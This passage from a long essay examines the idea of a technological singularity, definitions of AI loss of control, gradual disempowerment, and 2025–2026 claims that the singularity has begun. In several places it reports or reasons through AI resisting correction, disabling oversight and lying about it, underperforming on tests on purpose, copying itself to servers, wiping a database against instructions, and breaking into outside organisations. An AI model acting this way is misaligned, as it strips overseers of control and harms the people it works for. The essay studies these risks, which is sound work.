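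Supporters spoke more frankly about the word "singularity". In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one of them reported that people in the pub who had heard of the singularity would answer "ah, Kurzweil!" Another thought the term sounded pseudoscientific, and a third thought it had "pretty much lost its meaning". These are only a few comments, but they describe a real handicap, because an institute that feared superhuman machines had to keep explaining that it was not promising eternal life.

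Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, avoided the word "singularity" because, he wrote, people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopia. Most of those meanings had no bearing on his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He also didn't want to depend on growth curves. He thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously than the possibility that the world economy's history pointed to another great acceleration.

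He kept the intelligence explosion, though, and quoted Good's 1965 passage, including its proviso about docility. In 2014, people could forecast a loss of control without using the word "singularity", but a rapid rise in machine intelligence was still central to the best-known version of that forecast.

### Why a machine might resist correction

The basic reason to expect a machine to resist correction does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company wants a customer-service system to resolve complaints but scores it on how many it closes. The system closes 1,000 a week, many without solving anything. If engineers correct its goal, it will close only 600 a week. If it tries to prevent the correction and fails, they will switch it off and it will close none.

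Suppose also that the system always chooses the option that closes the most complaints on average. If its chance of preventing the correction is p, resisting closes an average of 1,000p complaints a week and accepting closes 600. It will therefore resist only when p is above 60 per cent. It does not need to hate people, fear death or be conscious to do so, because preventing the correction is a good way to close complaints. The same would be true of almost any other goal that the correction would change.

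Nothing in this calculation becomes infinite, and an engineer who knew the goal and the numbers could predict the result exactly. Capability matters because it raises p. A system with a 10 per cent chance of success would cooperate, and the engineers could not tell from its good behaviour what it would do with a 90 per cent chance.

The example makes strong assumptions about the system's goals. A system whose goal covered only the current complaint would have no reason to protect its future, and one with no stable goal would not resist consistently. Engineers do not write today's language models as calculators of this kind, and nobody knows how far training gives them lasting goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was making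 a mistake. But it would have less reason to defer as it became more confident, even if it was wrong.

Badly specified goals are common in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

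### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a situation as loss of control if nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and if getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". The new definition more clearly covers cases in which people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly, such as shutting down every data centre on a continent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. It adds that a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive with no say in their future.

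According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require three conditions at once: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that let them do so. The report gives no probability. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about all three conditions, which is partly why the argument is so hard to settle. Evidence that a system can deceive its testers does not show that it would do so in ordinary use, or that anyone would give it access to something important.

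The laboratory evidence is mixed. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that a high score would restrict their use. One copied code to new servers after being told the code was its own. But models also failed to get past simple obstacles, such as the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and the report judged in February that they could not operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. Models had also become better at recognising tests. In the complaints example, a system that could distinguish a test from real use could detect when its actual chance of success was above 60 per cent.

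The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much broader definition, covering risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's database after the user told it not to change anything. The European definition arguably covers this case, because nobody had reliably directed the system, but the international report's definition does not, because regaining control was easy.

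Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" covers permanent harm that is as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a threshold that American officials use for national emergencies. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost.

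The scheme helps officials decide what to report by separating brief disruptions from global catastrophes, but it is less helpful about reversibility. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore has no place for a permanent change that does little economic damage. In Kurzweil's future, for example, kindly machines look after people who decline to merge with them. Those people could live in comfort, with no economic damage, and still be unable to correct or stop anything.

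### Losing influence without an explosion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It treats the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions, mostly as a question of personal autonomy. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes passively ceding control in its definition of loss of control.

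*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a full argument about passive loss of control. It points out that people influence the economy, culture and the state through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Even a ruler who doesn't care about the public has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

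If AI systems can do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, that second source of influence disappears. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to drive the change as machine alternatives to people appear in almost every role, including friendship. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or betraying anyone. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that protects such firms falls behind its neighbours.

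States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test of the argument, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, probably because it had a strong democracy before it found oil. Institutions can therefore outlast the dependence on taxing work that helped create them, at least for some decades and while the country still needs people for everything except revenue.

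This argument also challenges Nordhaus's suggestion that people could live on the income from machines they own, because the state that protects their property might no longer need the owners. Voters can use politics to correct the economy only if politics stays responsive while the economy changes. If the richest companies also run the systems that write the news, advise ministers and draft the laws, people who lose influence in one area will find it harder to recover influence in another.

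Some early evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens people's ability to take over again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI assistance for several months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These small effects on individuals fit Dennett's worry about lost skills, but they fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to govern itself.

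The conference version by Kulveit and colleagues has a blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view rather than reporting a measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) correctly observes that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption matters because people who remain essential to even a few important tasks keep some bargaining power. But the improvement can be slow. Even with economic growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year and no feedback loop, machines might take over one task after another until little was left for people to do. Kaczynski had described much the same drift, and Joy brought it to a large audience in 2000.

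### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies then paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved the release of a new model.

In these cases, AI systems exceeded their authority before people stopped them. Under the European wording, the cases arguably count as loss of control, since nobody was reliably directing the agents. They do not meet the international report's definition, because the companies regained control at a cost they could afford. In Stix and colleagues' terms, they look like deviations, unless the damage was far greater than reported.

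They are still stronger evidence than anything in the February report. According to that report, misbehaving models in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or were caught. In July the agents succeeded against a target outside the laboratory. Whether people can reverse such an event depends partly on how soon they notice it, because they can't stop a system until they know what it is doing.

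However, the incidents are much better evidence of what agents will do to complete a task than of whether they would resist being shut down, and better isolation of the tests might have prevented them. The pauses count against the strongest version of Vinge's argument from competition, since companies in a fierce race did stop. But the pauses were temporary and came after public embarrassment, whereas Joy had asked for a permanent stop.

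### "Beyond human control" as a definition

Reference works, meanwhile, again link the singularity with loss of control. A common encyclopedic definition is a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control and changes civilisation unpredictably. "Beyond human control" could mean that nobody can slow technology down, or that nobody can direct the machines. The older texts differ on both points.

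| Text | Can people restrain the growth of technology? | Can people direct the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's essay, 1955 | No, though they can manage its effects | The question does not arise |
| Ulam's report, 1958 | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Good's paper, 1965 | Not discussed | Yes, if the first machine is docile |
| Vinge's paper, 1993 | No, because of competition | No |
| Kurzweil's book, 2005 | Hardly, since the curves continue through wars and depressions | People merge with the machines |
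| Chalmers's paper, 2010 | Perhaps, since people might choose not to build them | Left open |

Vinge's 1993 paper is the only one that fits the definition on both readings, and "beyond any hope of control" may well be the source of the phrase. Good's 1998 view that people could not prevent the machines from taking over also fits, but he did not call it a singularity. Von Neumann fits only if "control" means holding technology back, and Ulam's sentence about him contains neither claim.

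If the definition of the singularity includes loss of control, anyone who expects an intelligence explosion but thinks that people will stay in charge has to say that there will be no singularity. What Kurzweil has forecast for decades would not count as one either, although he did much to popularise the word.

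## The claim that the singularity has begun, 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. He expects people to stay in charge, so he could not be describing a singularity under a definition that includes loss of control. Elon Musk had made the same claim in January, and the founders of other technology companies have said similar things since. They mean different things by the word, and only some of them have offered evidence.

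### Altman's smooth curve

Altman came to the claim in stages. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it could be about either the idea that people live in a simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he thought its most significant use was to speed up AI research. He conceded that this was not a system rewriting its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other self-reinforcing loops: revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make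 more robots.

The event horizon suits Altman's picture in one respect. A traveller notices nothing special when she crosses the horizon of a large black hole, and Altman thinks people living through the singularity will notice less than they expect because they soon take each wonder for granted. But a traveller who crosses a horizon cannot return, and Altman gives no evidence that people could no longer turn back in June 2025. His closest claim is that researchers already had the hardest scientific insights, which makes superintelligence more likely but not unavoidable. Fortune (2025) took his phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, a meaning unrelated to horizons.

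"The Gentle Singularity" describes progress as an exponential that looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". An exponential looks this way from every point on it, so the curve gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025. Hofstadter had made the same objection to Kurzweil's claim that the curve has a "knee" where growth turns sharply upward.

Like Altman, Vinge allowed for a slow takeoff. He accepted that it might last decades and that people might disagree about when it began, but he expected a rupture after which people would have to discard their models of the world. Altman expects people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes as before, and to find new work as they did after the industrial revolution. He finds it hard to imagine what scientists will have discovered by 2035, but that uncertainty is about particular inventions, and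 the old models of human life mostly survive in his forecast.

He also seems to have dropped Vinge's main condition, the existence of superhuman minds. In June 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still reported that Altman expected these by the end of the decade. A month later he told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and then "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Some outlets turned this into a single sentence without the "like", which makes an offhand remark sound like a formal announcement. In the same interview he also spoke of "one crazy exponential", a smooth curve that fits badly with the idea of a decisive moment.

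Journalists had to define the singularity themselves, and their definitions differed. *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) defines it as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) interprets Altman as saying that AI can now improve itself, and that the rapid progress to follow may be hard to control.

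### Musk, the Collisons, Hassabis and Clark

Musk, who runs a competing AI company, posted in January that people had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports. He repeated the claim in late July. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one post that gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, so the argument depends on which things he means.

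Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in an August letter that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" and that they had been running the company on that assumption (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median newcomer of 2025 had earned at the same stage. These figures are evidence of a change in how people start companies. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, in which one-person firms have increased by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation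 of larger firms has hardly changed. AI that writes software and does the accounts would explain both findings, even if it did not improve itself.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, is often quoted alongside the others, but his claim is different. He thinks people will look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". The word "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, though perhaps not far off. The remark was circulating by late May 2026, and Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* gives it in full.

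Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument. In May 2026 he published a short story in his newsletter imagining what a good singularity might be like (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, where he told officials that the year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity "has now begun", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He means a loop that runs through science as a whole, in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow developers to build better AI.

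Clark also presented a scenario he called "singularity-esque", an extreme case by Anthropic's economists in which American output grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little over 9 per cent a year for four years, and less if some of it is inflation. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus set as the threshold for an economic singularity.

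### Interests, and who stays in control

All of these people stand to gain if others believe them. An investor who thinks AI progress feeds on itself will pay more for a share in whichever company is ahead and worry less about its current losses. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports in *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Stripe earns fees when its customers get paid, so it benefits from a boom in new businesses, whatever the cause of the boom.

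Self-interest does not explain everything they say. In Bangkok, Clark also called for common rules and for the industry to develop and share ways of slowing AI down, which could cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". The distinction is mathematically correct, since an exponential has no singularity.

Musk forecasts that people will lose control. In interviews in late 2025 and early 2026 he said that in the long run AI, not people, will be in charge, and that it is hard to imagine people controlling something vastly more intelligent than they are. The others' announcements contain no such forecast, although some reports of them suggest one. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a version of a Reuters story, describes the singularity as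 the point where AI development outpaces human control. Clark himself made a conditional forecast, like Good's in 1965. At another session of the meetings he said that people could control AI if they took the problem seriously, but that companies should not make the decisions alone. He also warned that systems might soon do research faster than people could supervise it, and that governments had only a few years to act.

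Altman's position is harder to make consistent. He writes in his essay that the best way forward is to solve the alignment problem first, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But if people had already passed an event horizon in June 2025, they passed the point of no return before solving alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to reassure readers when the default outcome was clearly not fine. Altman does not claim that anyone has solved the problem since, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as saying that rumours of people who think they have "sufficiently solved alignment" make him nervous.

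According to Kahn, Musk and Altman have both described merging with computers as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Kurzweil had also predicted a merger, but he presented it as the next stage of human evolution, not as a last resort.

### What could show the claim false

The claims differ in how easily anyone could test them.

| Speaker | What seems to have begun | What would count against it |
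|---|---|---|
| Altman | A steep stretch of a smooth exponential | A lasting slowdown in AI progress |
| Musk | Machines outdoing people at many tasks | Very little, since this was true long ago |
| The Collisons | A boom in new and fast-growing businesses | Stripe's figures returning to their old trend |
| Hassabis | The approach to a singularity | A long period in which no singularity follows |
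| Clark | A loop from AI through science to better AI | Discoveries that bring no faster progress in AI |

A slowdown would refute Altman's claim about the curve, but no observation could show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than 2015 or 2035, because an exponential has no special point that could mark the beginning. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed a related problem, that every new AI ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

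A feedback loop is easier to test because it should change the shape of the curve. If AI is speeding up its own development enough to matter, progress should accelerate even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Cunningham and his colleagues defined a self-sustaining acceleration this way. Both inputs have grown quickly, so a company would need a controlled comparison. It could give some of its research teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, then compare what they achieved.

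Clark's figure of $44 trillion in output for 2030 is more specific than most forecasts of a singularity. But it assumes certain conditions, so if output falls far short, Clark can answer that those conditions did not hold.

### Is AI speeding up AI?

The most direct evidence is a September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that the company's AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they may have rated their own work too highly or counted a job as led by Claude when a person had already made the important choices.

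Even if the figure is right, it implies a gain in speed of only about 35 per cent. If people do the other 74 per cent of the work at their old pace, the company completes 100 units of work in the time it used to take for 74. To double the pace, Claude would have to lead half of the work. This calculation may understate the gain, because it leaves out the help that Claude gives people with their own share, or overstate it, because it assumes that the tasks Claude leads matter as much as the rest. The result is consistent with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, which finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

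The gain grows steeply at higher shares, to tenfold if Claude led 90 per cent of the work and a hundredfold if it led 99 per cent. A loop of this kind could therefore look weak until shortly before it became strong. Whether it becomes strong depends on the last few tasks, such as choosing what to study or waiting for a long experiment, which are probably the hardest to hand over.

According to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of the company's new code in May. This is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because writing code is only one part of research, and faster coding can move the delay to testing or training.

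METR measures something closer to independent work. Its "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes on half of its attempts. The horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months.

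A feedback loop would shorten doubling times, but so would a sudden increase in spending on chips. Hyperbolic growth would also require doubling times to keep shrinking, and a single drop from seven months to three or four is not enough to show that. METR found a horizon of at least sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot yet tell whether the doubling time has fallen again. A horizon at which a model fails half the time is also a poor guide to its performance on work where failures have serious consequences.

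The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, to about 15 points a year. It has stayed close to that since, at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. In the model of Cunningham and his colleagues, each point corresponds to a fixed percentage gain in software efficiency, so a steady rise in the index is compatible with exponential progress. A self-sustaining acceleration should bend the line upwards, which had not clearly happened by September 2026.

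AI could still be contributing even if progress follows a straight line, because research may have been getting harder and progress might have slowed without AI's help. The steady rise is evidence against an explosion already under way, but it does not rule out a feedback loop just strong enough to offset the growing difficulty.

The most striking results are in mathematics. According to Kahn, OpenAI published 722 papers in October that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems. Altman had written in 2025 that the next year would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and he was right about this, even if some of the proofs turn out to contain errors. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post in July that he thought the singularity might have arrived, and he also cited mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve.

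But most mathematical proofs do nothing to improve the next AI model. Clark's loop needs discoveries that lead to better chips, cheaper electricity or more efficient training. Proofs are also unusually easy to check by machine, so success with them may not carry over to medicine or engineering, where ideas have to be tested in the physical world. Mathematicians expect to need months or years to understand what OpenAI's model has produced. In their field, at least, people are already struggling to keep up, which is how Kahn defines the singularity.

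### The dissent

Days after Altman's interview, Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, said in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. The University of Sydney's summary, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), says that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Training normally fixes a model's internal settings, and using the model does not change them. This is a fair objection to the idea of a program rewriting itself overnight, but not to Good's version, in which a machine designs a better successor and need not change itself. Axios points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing centres, an objection that applies to Good's version too.

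Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape people's control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He argued that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, they were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. OpenAI's ability to shut them down is good evidence that people had not lost control. The origin of the goal matters less, because a machine can resist correction in order to finish a task a person assigned.

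Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a broader case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years after the first power stations, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as limiting what a system may do, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They think controlling AI will become a large part of many people's jobs.

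Their argument about adoption weakens the case for Clark's 2030 scenario more than the case for a feedback loop inside an AI company. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and patients before it changes how it works, but an AI developer can use its new model as soon as it is ready. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, the company handed over a substantial part of its research to AI in half a year. Their optimism about control has also been harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when one of the ordinary precautions, isolating a system during tests, failed, though better precautions might still work.

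In his September 2026 essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", the technologist Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would count against the view that AI is already accelerating AI research. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra counts as artificial general intelligence. His objection matters most for Vinge's version of the singularity, which requires a superhuman mind, because a machine that falls short of people in general ability is not one. Altman's and Clark's versions do not require a superhuman mind yet.

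Some of the dissent comes from the claimants' own companies. Also in September, 22 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Clark himself. According to press reports, they found no intelligence explosion so far. ABC Color describes the paper as a request for laws to prevent one, and as a warning that machines, not people, now produce the code used to develop AI, unlike a year earlier. Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent suggests that machines produce most of this code, but not all of it.

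A month or so later, Clark told the officials in Bangkok that the singularity was here. He can hold both views if by "singularity" he means something milder than Good's explosion, a loop that has started to work but is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself. He also expected science in general to speed up in "the coming years". If he does mean this milder singularity, he and Hassabis may disagree about little except the point at which it begins.

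### Vinge's signs and his deadline

In 1993 Vinge predicted two signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and people in other occupations would run into the same wall that science-fiction writers had. Kahn's account of the mathematicians resembles both predictions. Some are grieving for the achievements that people will no longer have the chance to make, and some question the point of carrying on, while others see plenty of work in making sense of the new proofs.

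The two trends that Vinge later told people to watch have also moved in the direction he thought would favour a singularity. Developers train neural networks instead of specifying them by hand, and these networks now write much of the code at the companies that build them.

The essence of the singularity, as Vinge described it, is still missing. Today's systems surpass most people at many kinds of mental work, but nobody has shown that any of them surpasses people at mental work in general, and people still direct the research that produces the next systems. Vinge also thought the transition might surprise even the researchers responsible. Instead, executives have been announcing it in interviews and letters to investors, while other experts deny that it has happened. A hard takeoff would be obvious without announcements, so the disagreement fits Vinge's soft takeoff better, but people would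 disagree in much the same way if no takeoff had begun.

Telling the Future compares the present with Vinge's forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Vinge also said, more carefully, that he would be surprised if such intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and Altman's for AI that surpasses people both fall between those years. At the end of 2026, Vinge's forecast has about four years left. If no superhuman machine exists by the end of 2030, his dates will have been wrong, and the 1998 outcome he ranked second, no singularity at all, will deserve more attention than it gets now.
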